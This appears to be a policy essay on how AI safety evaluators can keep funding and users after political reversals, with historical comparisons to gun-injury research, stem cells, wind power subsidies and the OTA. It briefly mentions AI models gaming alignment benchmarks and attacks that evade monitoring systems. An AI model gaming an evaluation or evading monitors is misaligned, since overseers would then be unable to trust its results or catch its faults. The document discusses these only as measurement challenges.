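Governments still use evaluations of hacking and biology capabilities, and demand from developers has grown. OpenAI has asked outsiders to test for both, and SecureBio works with OpenAI, Anthropic and the European Commission. A researcher who built a biology test for the 2023 executive order therefore has more potential users than before. Cybersecurity researchers do too, although the classified American benchmarking process is closed to most of them.

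Fairness research did not find a comparable buyer. None of the five embedded assessments in the table is mainly about discrimination, and METR's list of projects for its $71 million does not mention it. Developers may test for bias with their own staff, and donors may support outside work, but the EU is still the clearest user of independent tests. Misinformation research is worse off. Transluce studies manipulation by AI models, and one of the EU contracts covers it, but developers that let evaluators inspect their training runs can't replace the agencies and platforms that misinformation researchers lost.

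Reliable methods are scarce even for the subjects with many users. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk about verifying and auditing as if the science were further along than it is. Cotra works at METR, which benefits from that talk. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove false, and a model that scores well on an alignment benchmark may have learned to game it. A research group that found a dependable way to tell an aligned model from one that games the benchmark would have users at Anthropic and OpenAI and in Brussels, whatever the White House did with its Accord.

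## What happened in other fields when political support was withdrawn

AI evaluators have had less than two years to find out whether developers and donors can replace government users. Four older American cases have run much longer. Congress discouraged federal research on gun injuries in 1996, President George W. Bush limited federal money for stem-cell research in 2001, a tax credit for wind power lapsed repeatedly from 1999, and Congress closed its own technology research office in 1995. Work recovered best where researchers could find other money and didn't need permission to continue. Four cases can't establish a general rule, especially since scholars tend to study famous conflicts rather than fields that disappeared without attracting attention.

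### Gun-injury research after the Dickey Amendment

In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". This restriction, the Dickey Amendment, did not ban research on gun injuries, but officials and researchers no longer knew what they could safely study, and funding fell. Congress later extended similar restrictions to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

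Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, compared gun violence with 29 other leading causes of death in the United States. They added up federal research funding from 2004 to 2015 and estimated how it rises with the death rate:

log F = a + b log m

where F is the funding for research on a cause of death, m is the number of deaths per 100,000 people, and a and b come from fitting the line to all 30 causes. They repeated the calculation with the number of medical papers in place of funding. A typical cause with the death rate of gun violence would have received $1.4 billion and produced 38,897 papers. Gun violence received $22 million and produced 1,738 papers, or 1.6% of the predicted funding and 4.5% of the predicted papers.

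The Trace (2017) reported that critics objected to the study's comparison of gun violence with sepsis, which killed about as many people but received roughly 140 times as much research money. The main result does not depend on that comparison. A more serious weakness is that Stark and Shah had no figures from before 1996, so they could not measure what the amendment changed. Part of the funding gap would probably have existed without the amendment, because injuries in general attract little research funding. Research on falls received even less money relative to deaths, although no law discouraged it.

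*Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, 2013) used a better design to measure the amendment's effect, comparing papers on firearms and young people with papers on other leading causes of death, before and after 1996. According to Stark and Shah, the number of gun papers increased between 1991 and 2010, but by less than expected.

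Other funders did not fill the gap. Stark and Shah counted only federal money, but they counted papers regardless of who funded them. The shortfall in papers was somewhat smaller than the shortfall in federal funding, so some researchers must have found other support or worked without grants. But if foundations and states had fully replaced the federal money, the number of papers would have been far closer to the prediction.

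President Barack Obama asked for $10 million a year for the CDC's firearm research in every budget from 2014 to 2017, and Congress refused each time, according to VICE. Congress provided $25 million for the 2020 fiscal year, split equally between the CDC and NIH, and repeated that amount in the following years. The Dickey Amendment was still in force with the same text, so the increase from almost no research money to $25 million a year came from a greater willingness by Congress and the agencies to pay.

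The new money was about 14 times the annual average in Stark and Shah's data, but only about a fifth of the amount their fitted line predicts. Its effect on research is harder to judge because their data end four years before the money arrived. New grants can pay for studies quickly, but they can't supply the experienced researchers the field would have trained over the previous two decades.

The closest parallel in AI is misinformation research, where scientists in 2025 had to guess, as gun researchers had, which words would lose them a grant. Both groups lost funding, but misinformation researchers also lost federal agencies and large platforms as users of their findings, while hospitals and local health departments still had a use for gun research.

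### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

Stem-cell researchers also faced a federal restriction, but many found other money. Scientists at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them promising for medicine, but extracting them destroys an embryo. In August 2001 Bush allowed federal money for research on them for the first time, but only on cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing) that already existed. There were 21 of these lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. Mouse cells had contaminated most of them, which made them less valuable for treatments. Bush did not restrict private or state money.

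Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American research the policy cost. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them each year, in the United States and elsewhere. For comparison, they did the same with 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that American scientists also pioneered in 1998 and that the policy did not affect. In simplified form, they calculated

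R = (s₂ / s₁) / (r₂ / r₁)

where s is the ratio of American to foreign papers that build on the stem-cell work, r is the same ratio for RNA interference, and 1 and 2 stand for the periods before and after the change. If R is 1, the policy had no effect. If R is 0.41, American output was 59% below the expected level. Their full model also adjusted for the age of each founding paper and for how often scientists cited it.

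| Period or group | American output compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| Top 25 universities, average after the change | About 33% lower |
| Other American institutions, average after the change | About 46% lower |

Furman and colleagues found that the difference from the expected level was no longer detectable by 2007. Estimates for a single year are imprecise, so this doesn't prove a full recovery. Their method also misses scientists who left for an unrelated subject or started an entirely new line of research.

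The top universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions recovered only in part. Interviews with scientists suggested that this was because leading universities found it easier to raise private money. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. The university had to keep this work physically and organisationally separate from federally funded research, so it needed space and administrators as well as money.

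Foreign partners also helped limit the decline. The number of papers by Americans working with scientists abroad fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number with only American authors fell much further. An American laboratory could leave the restricted part of a project to a partner in a country with looser rules, such as Britain or Israel.

California promised the most replacement funding. Its voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research in November 2004, but lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007. New Jersey was the first state to pay out research money, in December 2005, and in 2007 researchers had still received only a small part of what states had approved. The recovery began in 2004, so state grants could not have started it. The grants may have helped sustain it, and the prospect of California's money may have persuaded some scientists to stay in the field, though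 Furman and colleagues did not test that.

Bush announced the policy only in August 2001, and new projects usually take at least six months to produce a paper, so much of that year's steep fall must have come from the uncertainty before the announcement. Under President Bill Clinton, NIH had invited proposals for work on the cells, and Bush's officials put those proposals on hold while they reviewed the policy. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this uncertainty from that of the final rules.

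METR's fundraising in 2026 resembles Harvard's because in both cases donors gave a large sum to an organisation that was already prominent. Small evaluation groups may fare more like the less prominent universities and still be struggling years after the leading groups have recovered. American researchers who test AI for bias might move abroad, as the stem-cell scientists did, and join European teams that work for the EU's AI Office.

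However, stem-cell scientists kept the main users of their work, other scientists and drug companies. Most of the field also disagreed with the funding restriction and regarded the work as unusually exciting. A donor who replaced their federal grants could therefore restore most of what they had lost. An AI evaluator whose test was meant to inform a regulator's decision needs someone to pay for the test and, if that regulator no longer will, someone else to act on the result.

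### Wind power and the lapsing tax credit

Wind developers repeatedly lost and regained their subsidy. The federal production tax credit, created in 1992, reduces a wind farm owner's taxes for each unit of electricity the farm sells in its first ten years. The credit first expired in mid-1999. Congress then renewed it for only one or two years at a time, often after it had lapsed, and construction collapsed while developers waited for the renewal.

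Barradale (2010), in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, blamed the slumps in wind power on uncertainty about whether the credit would be renewed. Many people had instead concluded that wind power could not survive without the credit, but Congress had backdated each renewal, so the credit eventually covered every period. The earlier working paper, *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment*, explains the slumps with an example.

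Suppose wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents. With the credit, a developer can sell electricity to a utility for 3 cents. If everyone knows the credit is gone for good, the developer charges 5 cents, and a utility that values the power at 5 cents or more still buys it. But while renewal is uncertain, the developer still needs 5 cents because its bank assumes the credit won't be renewed. The utility won't pay more than 3 cents, because the developer would keep the extra 2 cents if Congress renewed the credit. Both sides therefore wait, even if the utility would have paid 5 cents if the credit had ended for good.

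A contract with two prices, one for each outcome, would solve this problem in theory. Barradale's interviews suggested that utilities avoided such contracts partly because they did not want Congress to learn that they would buy wind power without the credit. One utility did ask for two sets of bids in early 2005. The two sets differed by exactly the value of the credit, which supports Barradale's assumption that utilities captured the benefit.

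Barradale also surveyed people who had attended wind energy conferences, in May 2006. Only 9% thought that permanent loss of the credit would stop all new projects. But on average, respondents expected a third as many projects without it, so the credit itself mattered as well as the uncertainty. Only 8–9% of the people invited answered most questions, and people who attend wind conferences may be unusually optimistic about wind.

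In *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, Chen (2023) later used data on investments, contracts and electricity output to test the effect of uncertainty. Investors rushed to finish wind farms before the credit expired. As an expiry approached in 2011, they behaved as if the chance of renewal were only about 30%. Chen estimated that if renewal had been certain, 53% of that year's projects would have started about three and a half years later, with better turbines. The total number of projects over 11 years would have been roughly the same. Uncertainty therefore mostly changed when companies built. But Chen also estimated that 22% of wind farms would have been unprofitable without the credit.

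Companies that buy AI audits may have a similar reason to wait. A developer that expects Congress to replace the Illinois audit law could delay hiring an auditor until it knows which standard will apply, even if it would accept either one. The comparison is limited because a utility needs electricity whatever Congress does, while a developer that sees no use for an audit may never buy one unless a law requires it.

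The wind industry also provides a test of whether demand created by governments leads to new ideas. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) studied the earlier wind boom in California, most of which came before the 1992 credit, and measured important inventions by the number of highly cited patents. Filings of these patents fell steeply just as government incentives were creating a market worth billions of dollars.

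Nemet gives three explanations for the fall in patents. Manufacturers had quickly settled on one design, a turbine with three blades facing the wind, which left little room for radical alternatives. Inventors doubted that the incentives would last long enough to reward work that took several years. Federal research funding and presidential interest in energy were also declining, so the fall can't be attributed to the form of the incentives alone.

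Many small improvements cut the cost of Californian wind power by a factor of ten, despite the lack of major inventions. Demand from governments can also encourage invention. *Technological Spillover Effects of State Renewable Energy Policy* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2018) examined state laws that require electricity suppliers to use a certain share of renewable energy. Wind patents in a state increased in response to other states' laws, but not in response to its own. Inventors seem to have responded to the size of the whole market.

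If regulators adopt one test of a model's skill with pathogens, evaluators may likewise spend their time refining it instead of developing a better method. That would do more harm in AI than in wind power, because a good turbine design keeps working for decades, while developers can train models on a well-known test until it measures very little.

### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

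Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because many members felt they depended too heavily on experts from the executive branch. The office studied the likely effects of new technologies and set out policy options without recommending one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 OTA publications, including shorter papers and workshop proceedings. Critics thought the office was slow, duplicated other agencies' work and leaned towards the Democrats. Some Republicans particularly resented its criticism of President Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme.

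In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment as part of a wider effort to shrink the government. The office had 143 full-time staff when it closed that September (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996), and its last full annual budget was about $21 million. Supporters of the closure argued that other bodies could take over any essential work, but a proposal to move most of the analysts and money to the Congressional Research Service never became law.

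| Function | What happened after 1995 |
|---|---|
| Long studies of new technologies | The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published its first in 2002 |
| Outside scientific advice | Congress used the National Academies more at first, then returned to the earlier level |
| Policy options without a recommendation | No direct replacement; the National Academies generally recommend a course of action |
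| Early warning of future technologies | GAO did some, but in 2019 no agency claimed regular reports for Congress as its job |
| Oversight by a board with equal numbers from both parties | Ended |

GAO's replacement for OTA was slow and small at first. Seven years passed before it published a pilot study, on using biometrics such as fingerprints for border security. As late as 2007, the budget that legislators proposed for GAO's technology studies was far lower than OTA's had been, according to *Technology Assessment* (2007), a policy bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. OTA's total of 750 publications isn't directly comparable because it includes much shorter work, but the difference is still large.

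In 2018 Congress encouraged the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to create a more prominent science office, and GAO announced one in January 2019. GAO planned to expand from 49 specialists to as many as 140, almost as many staff as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had when it closed in 1995. The new office also had other duties, such as auditing federal science programmes. GAO's experience helped it win this support, since members of Congress could expand an existing team instead of agreeing to revive a controversial agency.

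Congress still needed advice on technology, but it had become less able to use it. A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that the number of committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, which left fewer people to read and use even a good report. This figure doesn't show whether Congress passed worse laws as a result, and no study of the closure has a comparison group as good as the one for stem cells.

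OTA's legal status gave it little protection. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still legally exists. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive it, but the final budget included no money for it. Members of Congress who want to protect the US AI institute with a statute would therefore also need to secure its funding every year.

The office's publication policy protected its past work much better. The office sent finished reports to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist, and Representative Rush Holt said in 2006 that many were still useful. If the US AI institute closed, researchers could also keep using the DeepSeek reports it published as CAISI, but not the results it has kept private since the summer of 2026.

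### Access to AI models

An evaluator who wants to study an unreleased AI model usually needs the developer's consent, and none of the older cases involved quite the same dependence. OTA's analysts relied mainly on outside experts, and the law required federal agencies to give them information. Gun researchers could use public death records, and privately funded stem-cell scientists could create new cell lines. An evaluation group with $71 million cannot build its own frontier model, and if Anthropic or OpenAI ends an agreement, more donations would not restore the group's access.

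Models that anyone can download are a partial substitute. They resemble the stem-cell lines that Bush approved, which researchers could obtain but were not the ones they most wanted. Researchers can develop a test of hacking skill using a model such as DeepSeek V4, which is months behind the leading American models. But they can't use it to find out whether a stronger, unreleased model has become dangerous, or how well a developer monitors that model internally.

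AI evaluators also have less time to recover. Stem-cell research took about six years to return to its expected level, and its founding papers were still useful by then. In about one year, AI models went from solving none of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises to solving most of them. An evaluation team that lost its funding in 2025 and regained it in 2031 would have to replace most of its tests.

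## How research can outlast a reversal

AI tests go out of date quickly, so an evaluation team gains more by keeping some users through a reversal than by waiting for former users to return. It can look for durable demand, which no single official or election can easily remove, and it can make its research portable, so that someone else can use the results after the first user leaves. A team can have one without the other, because durability depends on who the users are and portability depends on the research itself.

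The Illinois audit law creates fairly durable demand because repealing it would take a vote of the legislature, but a checklist that follows the law's exact wording would be of little use anywhere else. A good test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is very portable. Officials in three capitals and several developers want one, although any of them could drop it at short notice.

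Researchers have much more control over the portability of their tests than over how firmly a law protects an institute, which legislators decide. They choose what a test measures and how closely it follows one agency's wording. They can also check portability in advance by asking a second user to run the test, whereas nobody can check in advance whether a law will survive.

### The argument against relying on regulators

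After 2025, an evaluator could reasonably argue that a research programme needs several users, because political support can change faster than the programme matures, and work with only one user fails when that user leaves.

Political support changed quickly in the United States. The 2023 executive order lasted less than 15 months. ARIA, the NIST programme that carried out part of the order, took 18 months from its launch to produce its main pilot report and 28 months to produce its planning manual. Scale AI published its chemistry benchmark 20 months after announcing its agreement with the US institute, which officials renamed twice in between.

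Support doesn't always change, though. Britain's institute kept its budget after its renaming, and the EU gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on the planned date. The risk also depends on how long a project takes. A team that can finish a small benchmark in a few months may deliver it before the policy changes. Training auditors and measuring how much a model helps people with a dangerous task take longer, so those projects are at greater risk.

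Research can survive the loss of its only user if others could use it too. Humane Intelligence's red-teaming report remained unpublished at NIST, but the organisation used a similar method in Singapore. Losing a user does the most damage when that user controlled something the researchers can't replace, such as access to an unreleased model or the right to publish the results.

Instead of several users, one very durable user might be enough, or one user and a few others who would take the work if offered it. The general idea is redundancy, which Rost includes among the requirements for resilient governance, along with institutional diversity and avoiding single points of failure. Rost's example is the software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Jurisdictions choose among several tools independently, so one bad tool can't compromise the whole country's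 system. But no national body monitors the tools, and the jurisdictions don't share data on how well the tools perform.

Evaluators could face a similar problem. If the US, the EU and the UK each buy a different biology test, a team that loses one of these customers could still sell to the other two, but officials may be unable to compare the scores.

### How much a second user helps

The value of a second user depends on whether both are likely to leave at the same time. Suppose that each user has a 25% chance of withdrawing in any year, that users who leave never return, and that the team finds no replacements. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The probability that a single user remains after four years is

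0.75⁴ ≈ 0.316, or about 0.32.

If two users decide independently, the team has nobody left only when both have withdrawn. The probability that at least one remains is

1 − (1 − 0.316)² ≈ 0.53.

Now suppose that part of the risk is shared. Each year there is a 10% chance of a political swing that removes both users at once. To keep each user's total risk at 25%, the chance *q* that a user withdraws for its own reasons in a year without a swing must satisfy

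0.90 × (1 − q) = 0.75, so q = 1/6.

The probability of four years without a swing is 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.656. If there is no swing, each user remains for all four years with probability (5/6)⁴ ≈ 0.482. The probability that the team still has at least one user is therefore

0.656 × [1 − (1 − 0.482)²] ≈ 0.48.

The same steps give the figures for larger numbers of users.

| Users at the start | Chance that at least one remains after four years, if they decide independently | The same chance with a 10% yearly risk of a shared swing |
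|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

When users share the same risk, even a hundred of them would not raise the chance above 0.66, because that is the chance that the swing never comes. A team should therefore look for a user whom the swing would not affect. Finding a more durable user can help as much as finding a second one. A single user with a yearly risk of just under 15% is as likely to remain after four years as at least one of two independent users who each have a yearly risk of 25%.

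A second user also makes some disruption more likely, because a team with two independent users has about a 90% chance of losing at least one within four years, compared with 68% for a team with one. A team with two users therefore has to be able to survive on part of its income.

The risk that two governments will both drop a line of research depends on its subject. The American and British institutes both narrowed their remits within four months in 2025, and both moved away from bias while keeping hacking and biology. A researcher who had both institutes using a bias test got much less protection from the second than from the first, while one with a biology test kept both users.

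### Selling to several governments

SecureBio has contracts with both the US government and the EU, so a policy reversal by one can't cancel its contract with the other. In February 2026 the organisation announced that its work for the EU's AI Office was its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after an earlier award from CAISI.

Some of the European work would be easy to reuse elsewhere. Over three years, SecureBio will fit its existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's evaluation system. It will also run studies that compare models' scores with those of human experts. These comparisons are useful to any buyer, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what a trained virologist would get. SecureBio will also write custom tests to fill gaps in current coverage, but these will be harder to reuse because the Commission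 will keep them private.

Support from both governments could still fall for the same reason. Both want these tests because they fear AI could help someone build a biological weapon. If good studies found that models gave attackers very little help, both might lose interest, whoever was in office.

Winning government contracts is hard for small groups. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to bid with a partner, and told all bidders they needed at least one significant earlier project. The post also complained that the same consultancies kept winning AI tenders by default because they knew the paperwork. Its writer worked at a company that helps bidders and had a commercial reason to stress the paperwork, and specialists later won the contract for biological risks. But the advice about earlier projects is plausible. A group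 that already has a government client will find the next one more easily, so this strategy is hardest for groups that depend on a single user.

### A basis in statute

Members of Congress have tried for more than two years to make the US institute harder to abolish. In 2024, a Senate committee approved a bill to establish it in law, and four senators from both parties introduced a new version in February 2026, according to MeriTalk. Baksh (2025) reported in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* that Representative Jay Obernolte, who had sponsored the House companion to the 2024 bill, announced in early 2025 that he would try again.

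Obernolte's new bill is H.R. 9363. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in a draft dated June 16, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, the AI institute's fourth name. The commerce secretary would have to appoint a director within three months. The center would test American and foreign models under voluntary agreements and could run both classified and unclassified evaluations. It would also take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy. These provisions would have helped in the summer of 2026, when the White House gave classified testing to other agencies.

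The protection would be limited, however. The draft law would expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the centre would be protected during the change of presidential term in 2029 but would need a new law by early 2032. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so the bill would not have prevented the halt in publication. The centre would have no power to regulate. If a developer gave the centre information about an activity, neither the federal government nor any state could use that information to regulate the activity. It is unclear whether this restriction would also cover the centre's own test results.

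The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the new figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would have exceeded the British institute's budget. He withdrew it because nobody could yet tell how much the centre would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the draft's 15-person limit on hiring technical experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more funding and promised to work on the amount.

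An authorisation is only permission to spend, so the centre could still end up like the Office of Technology Assessment, with a legal basis but no money.

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0 on June 25. Members added work on standards for AI agents, on interpretability, and on trends in AI systems that do AI research. By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). H.R. 9363 does not appear to have moved further by early December.

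Almost nobody in Congress seems to oppose the institute, but that has not been enough to pass a bill codifying it. Bipartisan support may even tempt legislators to attach codification to something more controversial. Obernolte's draft with Representative Lori Trahan would combine codification with a ban on many state AI laws, so one vote could protect the federal testers and cancel the state audits. Researchers who want the institute that uses their work to have a legal basis have to wait for a vote they can hardly influence, on a package they may otherwise dislike.

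### Presenting the work as national security

Officials in Washington and London stayed interested in hacking and biological weapons when they dropped bias as a concern, so researchers have a reason to present their work as national security. That description is accurate for many tests. A test of whether a model can take over a corporate network has always been about security, but a team that tests hiring software for racial bias could not honestly say the same of its work.

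Demand for security tests can be very strong, and evaluators who specialise in cybersecurity can have a user as powerful as the White House. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials finished the White House's August 2026 voluntary framework, which tests models for hacking, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies.

But the framework remained secret, CBS News reported. The June order also lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office. An outside team could therefore contribute a test and never learn how any model performed on it.

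Research kept secret for national security is fairly likely to keep its user, because few politicians want to cut a programme that protects the country from cyberattacks. But if the user does leave, nobody else can take up the results, because only officials with security clearance have read them. University researchers usually need publications to get jobs and grants, so they may be unable to accept this secrecy.

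A security label also narrows the work. The institute's 2024 strategy covered risks to individual rights, but H.R. 9363 specifically names only risks to national and economic security. Representative Valerie Foushee proposed an amendment to add child safety assessments, then withdrew it. Her withdrawal is weak evidence of narrowing, because Obernolte also withdrew his own amendments on money and hiring.

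Researchers may find other labels for their work that politicians accept. At the same June meeting, the House Science Committee voted 35–0 for the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, which would direct NIST to support research, testing and standards for detecting AI-generated content and tracing its origin. NIST had removed almost the same subject from its partner agreement in March 2025. Calling the work consumer protection attracted unanimous support without any need for secrecy. But this bill is not yet law either, and the committee's vote provides no money to write the standards.

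### Releasing tools and data early

The British institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, at least nine months before the government changed the institute's name and remit. Both SecureBio and CAISI have since used it. Teams that already have copies could keep using them even if a minister closed the institute.

Early release is most valuable when a sponsor might later become nervous about the results. The red-teamers whose report NIST withheld might have kept more of their work in use if they had agreed on a publication date before the exercise, or published their criticism of NIST's risk categories separately from the list of attacks. A sponsor may refuse such terms, but the team would at least learn from the refusal how easily its work can be used elsewhere.

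Test questions are harder to release than software, because developers can train their models on public ones. Detailed questions about pathogens could also help an attacker. A reasonable compromise is to release the software, the scoring method and a few sample questions, and hold back the rest. At least one organisation, and preferably more, still has to look after the hidden questions, or they may be lost in the next reversal.

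Free tools bring in no money, and a small team that publishes its best method may lose the next contract to a larger competitor that uses it. If the British institute stopped updating Inspect, the teams that rely on it would have to maintain it themselves or move their tests to other software. A fault in Inspect could also affect results in several countries at once.

Public computing resources could make open tools more useful to teams that have lost a funder. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme from 2024 that provides researchers with computing power and data. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, worried that rising costs could leave advanced AI research to large companies working "behind closed doors". A university team with Inspect and access to the programme could continue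 testing models that anyone can download, but would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

### Work that developers want anyway

Some evaluations need no political support because developers find them useful, as Anthropic did with Epoch AI's benchmark index. According to the letter published by the Office of Senator Ted Budd, leading developers consistently work with outside groups to evaluate capabilities and look for vulnerabilities.

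Developers are most likely to adopt tests that help their staff make decisions. A test that shows which attacks get past a monitoring system gives engineers something to fix the same week, whereas a single score for how dangerous a finished model is comes too late to change its training. Researchers who want developers to use their tests should therefore make them cheap to run repeatedly and specific about what went wrong.

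Researchers may gradually stop asking questions that developers dislike. A company can advertise a high score on a capability index, but it has little to gain from a test that might delay a release. A research group that chooses projects based on what Anthropic and OpenAI would use may improve their products while leaving the public without an answer about the risks. The evaluators now working inside these companies also depend on them for access and have to accept redactions.

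Developers' demand for safety research also depends partly on politics. OpenAI presents its agreements with outside evaluators as a way to meet its commitments to the White House, so if politicians lose interest, demand from companies and governments could weaken together. A research team that serves both may therefore have less protection than it thinks.

SecureBio has worked for a wider range of clients than most, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the American government and the European Commission. If one of them leaves, SecureBio can offer much of the same biological expertise to the others. But the Commission's AI Office may have to judge a developer that pays SecureBio, or one whose cooperation SecureBio needs for other work. As experts in a small field take on more clients, it becomes harder for a regulator to find one with no ties to the company under investigation.

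### Who prepares for the next law

If every group tries to suit several users, nobody may be ready when a particular law takes effect. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, for example, and auditors will need procedures for deciding what counts as a material failure to comply under that law. Developers running their own tests and governments in Europe have little use for such procedures, so a group that follows the advice to keep its work portable will leave them until later.

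This caution could be self-fulfilling. Legislators may postpone a law because the people and standards it needs are not ready, as the EU did with its high-risk rules. Every group that had avoided preparing would then feel vindicated, even though its caution had helped cause the delay.

This objection is correct about work that fits only one law, but much of what evaluators need for a new law is useful well before the law takes effect. They need people who can bring out a model's best performance, software that records tests properly, and expert scores for comparison. A team can keep these skills and tools current by using them for whoever wants them now, then adapt them to the law's wording shortly before it takes effect. For example, under its contract with SecureBio, the AI Office can start with the Virology Capabilities Test because SecureBio had already built it, and the people who work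 on such tests are still in practice.

That answer is weaker for compliance audits, which have less in common with testing a model. An expert in jailbreaks does not necessarily know how to check a company's internal controls. It fails for research that nobody wants in the meantime, because the team has no way to keep using its skills. Many stem-cell researchers kept working with private money, but most gun researchers could not, and misinformation researchers may not be able to either.

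Research groups also don't all need to prepare for the same law. If three or four teams prepare thoroughly for the Illinois audits, the rest can keep their work general and learn from the few that did. But those few would bear the whole risk of a postponement or a federal ban on state laws.

Governments can take on part of that risk by paying for preparation. SecureBio announced its European contract six months before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so it was paid while it prepared. Illinois could pay a few teams to run trial audits with willing developers in 2027. If Congress then overrode the state's law, the teams would lose a future client but would not have spent their own savings on preparation.
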